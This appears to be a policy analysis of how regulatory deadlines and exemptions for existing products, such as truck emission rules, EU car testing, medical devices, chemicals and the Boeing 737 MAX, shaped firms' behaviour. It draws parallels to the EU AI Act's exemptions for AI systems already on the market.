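*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) reports that EPA expected the new emission standards to add $3,230 to the price of a truck. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected $7,000 to $10,000, on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. Buyers also had little experience with the new exhaust technology and may have thought the old trucks more reliable.

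The rush to buy trucks early came from customers, and truck makers did not want it. FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) described a surge in sales followed by an equally sharp fall as a threat to truck makers' survival, because they depend on a long chain of suppliers that can't easily expand and contract. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 to 2006 and that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. Industry analysts at the time put the early purchases at around 55,000 trucks.

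The table shows American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class. The monthly figures come from Transport Topics' *Class 8 Truck Sales Plunge in April* (2007) and Reiskin's *June Truck Sales Plunge 57.9%* (2007). The total for the first half of 2006 is calculated from the reported percentage fall.

| Period | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to April | 89,820 | 64,489 | −28% |
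| April | 24,297 | 13,373 | −45% |
| June | 25,240 | 10,632 | −58% |
| January to June | About 140,000 | 87,300 | −38% |

The standard took effect on 1 January, but the steepest falls came months later. Transport Topics explains that buyers could still get trucks with 2006 engines until about April, when only scattered dealerships had any left.

These falls can't all be due to the standard. Truck sales follow the economy, and 2006 may have been an unusually good year for other reasons. To isolate the standard's effect, researchers have to estimate how many trucks hauliers would have bought without it.

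### How many trucks buyers bought early

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly Class 8 sales from 1991 to 2015. In simplified form, their model is

Sales = a + b₁(GDP) + b₂(oil price) + year effect + month effect + P(before) + S(after)

The year effect allows for good and bad years, and the month effect for seasonal patterns. "Before" is 1 in the seven months before July 2007, the month chosen as the start of the standard, and "After" is 1 in the seven months that followed. Both are 0 otherwise. P and S are therefore the extra sales per month that the other terms don't explain.

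By one estimate, hauliers bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected before the standard and about 5,230 fewer afterwards. Sales in the data averaged 14,367 trucks a month, so the surge was nearly a third of normal sales. Varying the length of the before and after periods from four to eight months gave surges of 2,200 to 7,400 trucks a month and slumps of 4,000 to 9,500.

The starting date is a weakness because the model treats most of the first half of 2007 as a surge. Hauliers bought 87,300 trucks in those six months, or about 14,550 a month, which is close to the 25-year average and 38% below the year before. The year effect probably explains why the model finds a surge, because it makes the model compare the early months of 2007 largely with the rest of that year. If sales fall steadily through the year, the early months look high and the later ones low. The year effect for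 2006 would also absorb most of a surge that raised sales throughout that year.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite the similar size of the surge and the slump as support for their theory that buyers changed the timing of their purchases but not the total. However, their method itself produces some of that similarity. They also had no comparison group, and oil prices rose 66% during 2007, so it is hard to separate the effect of the standard from that of fuel costs.

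Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the first problem in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* by comparing heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standard did not cover. If sales of all three rose together, the economy was a likely cause, but if only heavy truck sales rose, the cause was likely specific to heavy trucks. Sales of Class 8 trucks were 49% higher than expected in the second half of 2006. They were 11% lower than expected in the first half of 2007, a shortfall that could be due to chance.

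They nevertheless concluded that there was no firm evidence of early buying. They argued that early buying should cause a slump in sales right after the standard takes effect, and they found a clear slump only when they included the second half of 2007. They suggested that hauliers may have cut orders because a recession was coming, since truck sales usually fall before the economy does.

The recession is a serious alternative explanation for the late slump, but early buying should also produce a slump that deepened in spring and summer, because hauliers could still buy trucks with 2006 engines for several months. The recession can't explain why sales were so high in 2006.

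Their report compares four earlier estimates, from Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, the consultancies NERA and ACT Research, and contractors working for EPA. The table gives all five results.

| Study | Estimated surge | Estimated slump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NERA (2008) | 119,000 trucks in two years | 183,000 trucks in two years |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018 version) | 32,000 trucks in seven months | 36,000 trucks in seven months |
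| EPA's contractors (2021) | None | 15% in six months |
| ACT Research (2022) | 147,000 trucks in 21 months, including some smaller classes | Assumed equal to the surge |
| Freeman and colleagues (2022) | 49% in six months | 11% in six months, possibly due to chance |

The largest estimates are the least reliable. NERA compared sales with a forecast of 2% annual growth from 1995, so its estimate counts the whole boom of 2005 and 2006 as a response to the standard. ACT Research estimated a surge lasting 21 months but did not estimate a slump.

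Both sides of the dispute include interested parties. Environmental groups that favour stricter standards commissioned the report by Freeman and colleagues. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022) reported that Kenny Vieth of ACT Research dismissed the report's conclusion as nonsense. The American truck dealers' association, which has used the sales swings to argue against costly standards, cites a NERA figure of 104,077 early purchases, according to NADA.

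Sales records, the stock of old engines and trade reports from the time make some early buying in 2006 very likely. A total in the tens of thousands seems more plausible than one above 100,000, but none of the methods can give a precise number.

### Standards with no clear surge

The 2007 standard was one of several, and buyers did not respond to them all in the same way. An earlier standard took effect in October 2002, more than a year ahead of schedule, because most engine makers had agreed to that date in a court settlement. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied truck production in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2003 and found that it was 20% to 23% higher in the six months before the standard took effect. They thought early buying and other uncertainties buyers faced might explain the increase.

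Later researchers got different results. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong change in sales around the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards. The next table compares Freeman and colleagues' estimates of Class 8 sales with their model's predictions.

| Start of standard | Six months before | Six months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2002 | −25% | −34% |
| January 2007 | +49% | −11% (possibly chance) |
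| January 2010 | −24% | −27% |
| January 2014 | +7% (possibly chance) | +3% (possibly chance) |

The dealers' association says that orders for older trucks surged in 2009, before the final stage of the nitrogen oxide limit took effect. Sales that year were far below the expected level, but this doesn't prove the association wrong, because a few thousand early purchases might not show up in the total during a deep recession. The evidence for a rush before the 2010 standard is therefore much weaker than the evidence for one before the 2007 standard.

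Cost and unfamiliar technology may explain the difference. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins point out that the 2007 standard was the most expensive for manufacturers and required equipment that many hauliers did not know. Manufacturers met the 2014 standard, which limited carbon dioxide, by making trucks use less fuel. This made the trucks cheaper to run, so hauliers had less reason to avoid them.

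Fleets may again be buying trucks early, ahead of a new nitrogen oxide standard that applies from model year 2027. Some told Heavy Duty Trucking that they had already begun to do so. The same article included a forecast of a limited "strategic prebuy" in the second half of 2026.

Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025) reported that EPA was reconsidering the 2027 truck emission standard, which reduced the incentive to buy early. In July 2026, months before the standard was due to start, EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) proposed changes that included a shorter compulsory warranty on emission controls. EPA estimated that the proposal would add about 30,600 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions in 2030. A haulier that bought trucks early to avoid the full cost of the standard may have paid to avoid a cost that will not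 arise. A company that rushed a hiring system to market before EU legislators postponed the AI Act's deadline that same month could also have hurried unnecessarily.

### How much cleaner air the rush cost

Early buying has two opposite effects on pollution. It puts more new trucks built to the old standard on the road. But more trucks then compete for the same freight, so hauliers earn less from each one, and the oldest trucks are no longer worth running. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins show that the net effect depends on how dirty each group of trucks is and how long it stays in use, but they did not estimate it.

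Early buying can lower emissions at first and raise them later, as an invented example shows. Suppose hauliers buy 100 trucks early, each emitting 1 unit of soot a year, and retire 60 older trucks that each emit 2 units. Emissions at first fall by 20 units a year, because the new trucks add 100 and the retirements remove 120. Without the rush, hauliers would have retired those 60 trucks a few years later and bought 100 compliant ones, each emitting 0.1 units. From then on, emissions are 90 units a year higher than they would have been without the rush, until the early purchases are scrapped.

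The best available evidence suggests the long-run loss was small. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation Resources for the Future, compared EPA's original assumptions about the 2007 standard with what had happened by 2022. Early purchases had a minimal effect on emissions in 2022. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect in the years just after 2007, when the trucks bought early were newer and probably accounted for more of the miles driven.

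EPA's biggest mistake was to expect owners to scrap older trucks in general sooner than they did, and to underestimate how far those trucks would travel. The paper does not attribute these errors to the exemption, and owners can have many other reasons to keep a truck. But the errors show that a regulator can judge the standard for new products correctly and still be wrong about total emissions if it misjudges how long people will use the old ones.

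### Europe's new car test in 2018

On 1 September 2018, WLTP, a new laboratory test for fuel use and emissions, became compulsory for all new car registrations in the EU. A car that had passed only the old test could be registered in August but, as a rule, not in September. The table uses official industry figures from *New Passenger Car Registrations* (2018), published by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, and from the September issue of the same publication.

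| Period in 2018 | New cars registered in the EU | Change from 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Almost 1.3 million | +10.5% |
| August | Just over 1.1 million | +31.2% |
| September | 1.09 million | −23.5% |
| January to September | – | +2.5% |

August is usually the weakest month of the year. By a rough calculation from these figures, August registrations were about 260,000 higher than in 2017, while September registrations were about 335,000 lower. Sales over the first nine months still grew slightly, so the deadline mainly changed when people registered cars.

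Carmakers were much more active in this rush than truck makers had been in 2006. Some sold cars with the old approval at very low prices. Energy Bulletin (2018), citing figures from the market research firm JATO Dynamics, also reports that businesses registered many cars in August and that companies were clearing their stocks. Registering a car in August was legally sufficient even if no private customer had bought it yet.

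According to JATO, the main reason for the fall in September was that many models were unavailable because they had not yet been approved under the new test. Just Auto (2018) reported the same problem, citing another research firm, LMC Automotive. Some customers couldn't get the car they wanted, whereas early purchases alone would have left dealers with plenty of cars and too few customers.

The new test took longer partly because it covered far more versions of each car. A heavier wheel or a sunroof can change fuel use. Autovista24's *WLTP effect sees European sales drop dramatically as market balances out* (2018) reported that having to test every combination of options had caused timing problems.

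The fall varied widely between countries. Registrations dropped 30.5% in Germany and 12.8% in France, Autovista24 reported, and 28.4% in Finland, according to Statistics Finland's *In September 2018 the number of new passenger cars registered was 6,528* (2018). Companies differed even more. Volkswagen lost its usual place as the best-selling brand, according to The Daily Star's *New emission tests brake EU car sales in September* (2018), while Jaguar's registrations rose by a third, according to ACEA's *New Passenger Car Registrations by Manufacturer* (2018). This fits the explanation that some companies had more approved models ready than others, although new models and August discounts would also affect the figures.

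### When everyone needs a test at once

The European case is the closest of these to a shortage of testing capacity in AI. Let N be the number of product versions that need approval, c the number that test facilities can handle each month, and m the number of months available. The number still waiting on the deadline is

N − cm

if that is more than zero. Suppose 600 versions need tests, the facilities can handle 40 a month, and companies have 12 months. On the deadline, 120 versions still have no approval. If the technical rules come out three months late and companies can't start without them, the number waiting rises to 240. The facilities may have been able to handle a normal year's work without difficulty, but the deadline brings several years' worth of products to them at once.

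Carmakers could not respond to the shortage of testing capacity by testing less, because the law specified the test and a car could not be registered without approval. As a result, some cars were unavailable in showrooms. Most AI testers can't hold back a model, so a shortage of testers would lead to shorter or skipped tests rather than keep models off the market.

The two situations would be more alike where the AI Act requires approval from an outside body, as it can for safety parts that use AI in products that already need certification. Duties for those systems begin on 2 August 2028. If too few certifiers are ready by then, companies may have to hold back new products, while any system already on sale keeps its exemption. Manufacturers who expect long waits for certification would have a reason to launch before that date, even if they were willing to meet the new standards.

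Most developers of stand-alone systems, by contrast, assess their own products. They don't have to wait for an outside assessor, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result before launch. If they run short of time, they are therefore more likely to rush the assessment than to keep the product off the market.

Carmakers rushed to sell cars they had already designed and tested under the old rules. The August surge shows that companies will hurry to sell finished products before a deadline makes them unsellable, but not that they will finish new products faster or test them less.

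### Which products people hurry to buy

*Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets*, a Swedish study, examines how many cars, and which kinds, people bought early ahead of a reform that raised road taxes on new cars with high emissions. Households and firms brought forward purchases of those cars in particular, so the cars sold just before the reform had higher emissions than usual. The effect was strongest among buyers who could most easily act early or would find it most expensive to adapt. Dealers increased the effect by how they managed their stock.

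The least prepared AI developers likewise have the most to gain from selling early. If they respond as Swedish buyers did, the high-risk systems launched just before December 2027 will be worse on average than those launched at other times. The total number of launches may barely change, so counting them would miss much of the problem.

### Power plants and New Source Review

American law is more lenient toward old factories and power plants than toward old trucks. Under New Source Review, a permit programme in the Clean Air Act, a company that builds a large new plant has to install modern pollution controls. An existing plant is exempt until its owner makes a "major modification" that increases emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count as a modification, and owners and regulators have spent decades arguing in court about which projects are routine maintenance.

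The rule can discourage useful improvements. Suppose a power company could spend $20 million on better equipment that would save $30 million of coal over its lifetime and reduce pollution by burning less coal for the same electricity. Even a 10% chance that a regulator would call this a major modification and demand $200 million of new controls adds $20 million to the expected cost, so the company is better off leaving the plant alone.

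The exemption may also persuade owners to keep old plants open. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite New Source Review and car standards as prominent examples of rules that slow the replacement of old equipment. In 2004 List, Millimet and McHone reported, from data on manufacturing plants in New York State, that the programme reduced the number of modifications, but they found little evidence that it changed how many old plants closed.

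In a 2012 study, Bushnell and Wolfram examined how coal-fired power plants responded to changes in how strictly the government enforced the rule. When enforcement became tougher, owners of plants at risk of losing their exemption cut capital spending. An owner who had treated a large project as maintenance now had more reason to fear a lawsuit. But the researchers found no discernible effect on the plants' other inputs or emissions.

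Both studies found that owners avoid work that might end an exemption, but they don't support the stronger claim that this made the plants noticeably dirtier. The cancelled projects may have had little to do with pollution, or the effect on emissions may have been too small to detect among the other changes at a power plant.

Under the AI Act, an exempt high-risk system loses its exemption after a significant design change. The power-plant evidence therefore gives some reason to expect fewer large updates to exempt systems, especially once authorities begin to enforce the rule. Those systems could then make more harmful errors, depending on what the updates that were not made would have changed.

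### How far trucks and power plants resemble AI

The exemptions differ in what they cover, how long they last and who decides the timing.

| | Heavy truck | Coal power plant | General-purpose AI model in the EU | High-risk AI system in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must come before the date | Each truck's engine | The plant | The first version of the model | One sale of the design |
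| How long the exemption lasts | The truck's life | Until a major modification | Until August 2027 | Until a significant design change, or August 2030 for public authorities |
| How long the product stays in use | Often decades | Often longer than a truck | Usually one to two years for the leading companies | Varies, and can be many years |
| Who mainly decides the timing | The buyer | The owner | The developer | The developer |

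An exemption is worth much less for a product with a short life. A trucking company that buys an old-style truck avoids the new equipment for as long as the truck runs, but a developer may withdraw a language model before its two-year exemption ends. So the truck evidence is a poor guide to how deadlines affect the launch of a leading chatbot. It is more relevant to hiring software or an AI component in a machine, which customers may use for ten years.

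The legal exemption is also much easier to obtain for a high-risk AI system than for a truck. A haulier who wants 500 exempt trucks has to buy them all, find drivers for them or leave them idle, and perhaps retire other trucks early. These costs limit how many trucks hauliers buy before the deadline. An AI developer needs only one genuine sale to exempt all later sales of the same design, so the reward for launching early is far larger relative to the cost.

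A rush to beat the deadline would be harder to see in AI sales than in truck sales. Early truck purchases show up as tens of thousands of extra sales. An AI developer could exempt a product with one contract in November 2027, then sell it to hundreds of customers in the following years. Those customers would have no reason to hurry, because the exemption would still cover them. AI sales statistics could therefore look normal even if most of the market were exempt.

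The most important difference between early truck purchases and early AI releases is that the purchases cut no safety work. Manufacturers had finished and certified the old engines long before, so they could build a few thousand more without skipping a test. An AI developer may bring forward the release of a system that people are still designing and testing. Even a perfect estimate of early truck sales therefore would not show how many days of testing an AI developer would give up.

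## Case histories from medical devices, chemicals and aircraft

When firms fail to meet a new safety rule on time, governments have to change the rule or force products off the market. In five well-documented cases involving medical devices, chemicals and aircraft, they mostly let the products stay. EU legislators postponed a deadline for older medical devices, and the US Congress exempted two Boeing aircraft models from a requirement. US regulators left many older devices and chemicals unexamined for decades. The EU kept to its deadlines for registering chemicals, but companies filed many incomplete safety reports.

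### Europe's medical device deadline

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, after several scandals. In one, Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial instead of medical-grade silicone, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the rules. The new rules require better clinical evidence. Outside certifiers, known in EU law as notified bodies, must approve medium- and high-risk devices before companies can sell them.

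New devices had to comply from 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale until 26 May 2024. The postponement left the second date unchanged, according to the legal text in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023), so manufacturers had three years between the two dates instead of four.

The certifiers also needed approval under the new rules. Approval took 842 days on average, according to data from December 2021, and only 36 certifiers had it by January 2023, when the European Commission asked legislators for more time. The table gives the main figures from the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

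| Certificates and applications | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024 | 21,376 |
| Old certificates due to expire in the first five months of 2024 | 17,095 |
| Applications for new certificates by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| New certificates expected by May 2024 at the existing pace | About 7,000 |

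Most of the old certificates expired close to the deadline, probably because many manufacturers had renewed them shortly before the new rules began. This would have been a kind of rush, since renewing early kept a device under the old rules for up to three more years. But these devices were already on sale, so manufacturers didn't have to finish new products early.

Manufacturers were also slow to apply for new certificates. In June 2022 the MDCG, a group of national regulators, published a warning titled *Notice to manufacturers to ensure timely compliance with MDR requirements* (2022). The consultancy Casus Consulting told its readers this meant there would be no additional transition period. Seven months later, the Commission proposed one, without an impact assessment because the matter was urgent. Legislators adopted it in March 2023.

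The new deadlines were December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for the rest. Some certificates that had already expired became valid again. To qualify for the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024, according to RAPath's *Transitional provisions & timelines*, a guide for the industry. The next table shows how many applications certifiers received around that date, calculated from running totals in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

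| Period | New applications |
| --- | --- |
| September and October 2023 | 1,277 |
| November and December 2023 | 1,427 |
| January and February 2024 | 1,336 |
| March and April 2024 | 2,849 |
| May and June 2024 | 2,944 |
| July and August 2024 | 818 |
| September and October 2024 | 1,197 |

Applications clearly bunched around the deadline, doubling in the four months around it and then falling below their earlier level. Manufacturers were rushing to submit paperwork for existing products, so the surge doesn't show that anyone shortened a clinical trial.

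Many of the files were poor, but the rush doesn't seem to have made them worse. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reported that 65% of the files submitted in 2025 lacked at least half of the required information. Read the same way, the figures in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the certifiers' association Team-NB, are 77% for 2023 and 75% for 2024, the year of the rush. All these figures are rough because they come from the certifiers' own survey answers.

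### What the extension achieved

The extension probably prevented serious shortages. Certifiers had issued about 8,900 new certificates by the end of June 2024, more than they had forecast but far fewer than the number of old ones due to expire. Some of the expiring certificates didn't need replacing because companies were dropping those products anyway, but the original deadline would still have forced many devices that hospitals were using off the market.

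The European Commission concluded in its evaluation that the extensions gave "temporary relief" but did little to solve the underlying problems. Almost 60% of healthcare professionals said they had faced shortages in the previous three years. Only 52% of manufacturers planned to move their devices for rare conditions to the new system. High compliance costs can make such a device unprofitable no matter how long its maker has to comply.

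The effect on safety is harder to judge. Patients continued to receive devices that nobody had checked against the stricter rules. The Commission found no major safety crisis since the rules began, but it said that older devices still dominated the market, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the new rules. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, which could reflect better reporting.

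Certifiers, who had been in short supply, then ran short of work. Manufacturers filed about 10,600 applications in the year to October 2024 and about 3,400 in the following year, although one certifier also changed how it counted them. According to Team-NB, certifiers cut their own assessment staff by 8% in 2025 and their use of subcontractors by 21%. The association expected submissions to keep falling until legislators voted on another reform, which the Commission had proposed in December 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, that reform was still under negotiation in September 2026.

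Some of the fall was inevitable because manufacturers had just filed early to meet the May 2024 deadline. The association also has an interest in keeping its members busy. But if manufacturers are waiting for easier rules, they could all apply again at the last moment. Training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so certifiers could not quickly replace assessors they let go.

Some AI safety components in regulated products will also need a certifier's approval. The EU's device rules required every old product to pass a new assessment, which can overwhelm the assessors and was one cause of the device backlog. The AI Act avoids this problem by exempting systems already on sale, but that leaves those systems unexamined.

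### How an old exemption reached new hip implants

A 1976 American law exempted older medical devices, and the exemption later helped new ones reach patients with less scrutiny. Congress classified every new device as high-risk by default. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) describes the main exception, which was for devices "substantially equivalent" to a type sold before the law.

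There was a good argument for this exception. Without it, a company could have kept selling an old product while a competitor with a nearly identical one had to pay for clinical trials. The law would then have protected established companies without making patients much safer.

The exception became the usual way to bring a reviewed device to market. Under this route, named 510(k) after a section of the law, a manufacturer compares its device with one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* describes this as much cheaper and quicker than full approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. In the 2013 financial year, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and gave full approval to 44, according to Shapiro, a lawyer who works on device regulation.

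Congress meant high-risk devices to use the easier route only until the FDA either moved them to a lower risk class or required full approval. In 1990 it told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. Yet 19 types of high-risk device could still use the route in December 2012, according to the blog post *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018). One was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket.

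The equivalence route also allowed differences to build up. Suppose a company sold hip A before 1976. A second company makes hip B with a larger ball and shows that it is similar enough to A. A third makes hip C with a new socket and compares it with B. Each comparison may be reasonable, but C may differ greatly from A, and nobody has had to test either in a clinical trial. According to Policy & Medicine, the Institute of Medicine concluded that comparing new devices with earlier cleared ones could not amount to a review of safety and effectiveness.

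The best-known failure was the ASR hip, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received one when the company recalled it in August 2010. British data had shown that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. As these implants wear, they can release metal particles that damage surrounding tissue. The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements until 2016, 40 years after the original law.

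The exemption alone cannot explain the harm. European patients also received metal-on-metal hips, under different rules, and the Commission listed these implants among the problems that led to its 2017 reform. A short clinical trial could have missed failures that take several years to appear. Still, a full review would have let the FDA demand longer studies or better evidence before American surgeons used the implants widely.

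The "safe reference model" in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a closer parallel to the American device rule than the EU's exemption for older high-risk AI systems. It can carry a gap in an older model's testing over to a new one, while the exemption can't pass to new products because it covers only the same design. The code is stricter than the device rule, though, because the new model must score no higher than the older one on tests of dangerous abilities, and a device only has to be similar to an earlier one.

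### American chemicals that nobody had to test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling existing chemicals without first testing them. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. In 1994 they still made up most of the roughly 72,000 substances on the agency's list, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress.

EPA could order tests but rarely did. GAO reported that by 2006 EPA had required them for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about seven a year. At this pace, testing even the 2,800 or so chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities would have taken nearly 400 years.

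As GAO explained in 2009, the law also required EPA to demonstrate certain risks before it could make a company run tests, but EPA often needed test results to demonstrate those risks. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a testing rule could take three to five years to finish, and companies then needed another two years or more to do the work. A company could therefore keep selling an old chemical for years without testing it, and voluntary testing might give it a reason to stop.

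EPA tried to avoid this process by asking companies to volunteer data on the chemicals with the highest production. Companies could decline for any chemical, and they did for more than 200, but they agreed for most. This voluntary approach produced much more information than the testing rules had.

The law exempted old chemicals, and its review of new ones was also weak. Companies had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, but the law did not generally require them to test it first, so reviewers could have almost no data to examine. In a 2005 report, GAO found that the reviews gave only limited assurance that the agency would find risks before a chemical went on sale.

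In 2016, Congress changed the law to require EPA to review existing chemicals in order of priority, and to let it order tests without first proving that a chemical is likely to be dangerous. The reform also set deadlines for the reviews, and EPA missed most of those deadlines in the first few years. Finishing the reviews required enough qualified staff as well as the new legal power.

### Europe's chemical deadlines

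A 2006 EU law called REACH instead required companies to register existing chemicals and provide safety information, or stop selling them. Each company's deadline depended mainly on how much of a chemical it made or imported in a year.

| Deadline | Annual quantity per company |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more, and smaller quantities of some especially hazardous chemicals |
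| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes |

The EU kept to all three dates. By the last one, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, far more than the EPA had tested in four decades. Companies didn't have to wait for an official to judge their evidence, so the registrations did not create a queue like the one for medical devices. The European Chemicals Agency checked that each file was complete and usually examined the science later, if at all.

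Many registration files lacked important information. In 2015 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that more than half of the files it screened for high-volume chemicals failed at least one requirement. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety data missing from about three quarters of the files it checked. It chose suspicious files, so that share doesn't apply to all registrations. The law originally required the agency to check only 5% of files, and the EU later raised the minimum to 20%.

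Haste may have contributed to these gaps, but it was probably not the main cause. A company that ran out of time in 2010 could have completed its file in 2011, yet auditors were still finding gaps years later. Testing is expensive, and a company with a registration number could keep selling its chemical until officials checked the file. The deadlines led companies to submit documents, but later checks were needed to get the gaps filled. Developers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems will also mostly assess their own products, so their assessments could have the same weakness.

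### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress passed an aircraft safety law. It required any airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified after 27 December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which warns pilots of faults as they develop. The law therefore gave Boeing a strong reason to finish two new models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by that date.

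Boeing did not get the MAX 7 and MAX 10 certified by the deadline. In October 2022, it expected the MAX 7 to be certified that year or the next and had not begun certification flights for the MAX 10, according to Godlewski's *Boeing May Miss End-of-Year 737 Deadline*. The FAA told Godlewski that safety would determine the timetable and that only Congress could change the deadline. The FAA also said it would stop reviewing the existing alerting system on both models after the deadline, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

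Business Traveller's *Congress extends deadline for Boeing's Max programme* (2022) reported that if Boeing had missed the deadline, it would have had to redesign the alerting system on two 737 MAX models and go through a lengthy process to certify them as a new type. According to American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline* (2022), Boeing had orders for more than 1,000 of these aircraft and had reportedly threatened to cancel both models.

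Congress changed the rule in a spending law that took effect on 29 December 2022, letting the FAA certify both models without the modern system. News reports called this an extension, but Congress did not set a later date for installing the system. In return, Boeing had to add other safety features at its own expense. Under the U.S. Code, these include an improved way to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air and a way for pilots to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. Faulty angle readings had played a part in both crashes.

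The change made the deadline less credible. Boeing had two years' notice, missed the date and avoided the original requirement. Its position was unusual because cancelling the two models would have hurt airlines and suppliers as well as the company. A smaller manufacturer might not have persuaded Congress to help. Other large companies could still reasonably conclude that lobbying against a deadline may cost less than meeting it.

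The effect on safety is less clear. Pilots of the two new models will not have the modern system, but the substitute features also apply to MAX aircraft already in service, which the 2020 requirement did not cover. Supporters of the change argued that pilots would make fewer mistakes if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. There is no public estimate of whether the new package prevents more accidents than the original requirement would have.

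Congress also gave Boeing up to three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10 to complete the safety upgrades on older aircraft, according to AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022). At the end of 2025, the FAA still had not certified the MAX 10. Each year of delay therefore gave Boeing another year to fit safety features to aircraft already carrying passengers.

The long delay suggests the 2022 deadline did not lead the FAA to approve the aircraft too quickly. The FAA, like the FDA but unlike most AI testers, can keep a product off the market, and it was willing to let the deadline pass.

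### When companies expect a deadline to move

These cases show how deadlines can fail, but not how often. People write about the 737 MAX and the ASR hip because something went wrong. A deadline that every company met without trouble attracts fewer audits and news reports, so a collection of famous cases will overstate the failure rate. To estimate how common extensions are, researchers would need a list of all deadlines in an industry.

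Even so, governments have moved or weakened important deadlines repeatedly, as the table shows.

| Requirement | Date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New EU medical devices meet stricter rules | May 2020 | Postponed to May 2021 |
| Older EU medical devices get new certificates | May 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 or December 2028 |
| Older high-risk diagnostic tests in the EU get new certificates | May 2025, after an earlier extension | Postponed to December 2027 |
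| New American airliners have modern crew-alerting systems | December 2022 | Lifted for two Boeing models |
| Companies register existing chemicals in the EU | 2010, 2013 and 2018 | Kept |

Expecting an extension can make it rational not to prepare. Suppose a company saves S by putting off its preparations, but loses L if the deadline holds and it has to stop selling its product. If p is the chance that the government moves the deadline, the company gains on average by waiting when

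S > (1 − p)L

If S is $2 million and L is $10 million, waiting saves money on average when the chance of an extension is above 80%. If L is only $3 million, that threshold falls to about 33%. Companies with less valuable products therefore stop preparing first, which may help explain why so many manufacturers of older medical devices were not ready.

The companies' decisions also affect one another. If many of them wait, more products will be at risk when the deadline arrives, and legislators will be under more pressure to move it. A warning that the date is final may then have little effect, especially if the same government has issued one before and backed down. If the deadline does move, companies that prepared on time gain little, because their competitors can keep selling without having paid for the work.

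Legislators postponed the EU's high-risk AI duties in July 2026, so developers have a reason to expect another delay. This could lead them to put off risk assessments and record-keeping. It could also weaken the incentive to rush systems out before the cut-off date to qualify for the exemption. A developer that expects the date to move from December 2027 to 2029 has less reason to launch an unfinished hiring system in November 2027.

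## Rules designed to avoid a rush at the deadline

Legislators can reduce what a developer gains by launching just before a cut-off date, or leave that gain in place and protect testing time separately. Other industries have tried most of the possible designs, and each design they tried has caused its own problems.

Even a partial reform can help. In the model of early release, an exemption worth $5 million led developers to bring forward any launch planned for the 14 days after the cut-off date. Suppose the exemption lasts six months instead of two years and is therefore worth a quarter as much, $1.25 million. If the cost of hurrying (c) is still $50,000 per day squared, the limit is

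k = √(2 × 1,250,000 / 50,000) = √50 ≈ 7 days

The window only halves. But half as many launches now fall inside it, and each moves about 3.5 days on average instead of seven. If developers plan r launches a day, the total number of days by which they bring launches forward is

½rk² = rE/c

This total falls in proportion to the exemption's value (E), so a 75% cut in value removes about 75% of the lost days.

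### Exemptions that expire

An expiry date makes an exemption less valuable only if the product would still be in use after that date. For hiring software that customers use for ten years, with duties costing $2 million a year, replacing a permanent exemption with a two-year one cuts its value from $20 million to $4 million. The window for early launches falls from 28 days to 12. For language models that developers withdraw within two years, the exemption would have to expire sooner to make a difference.

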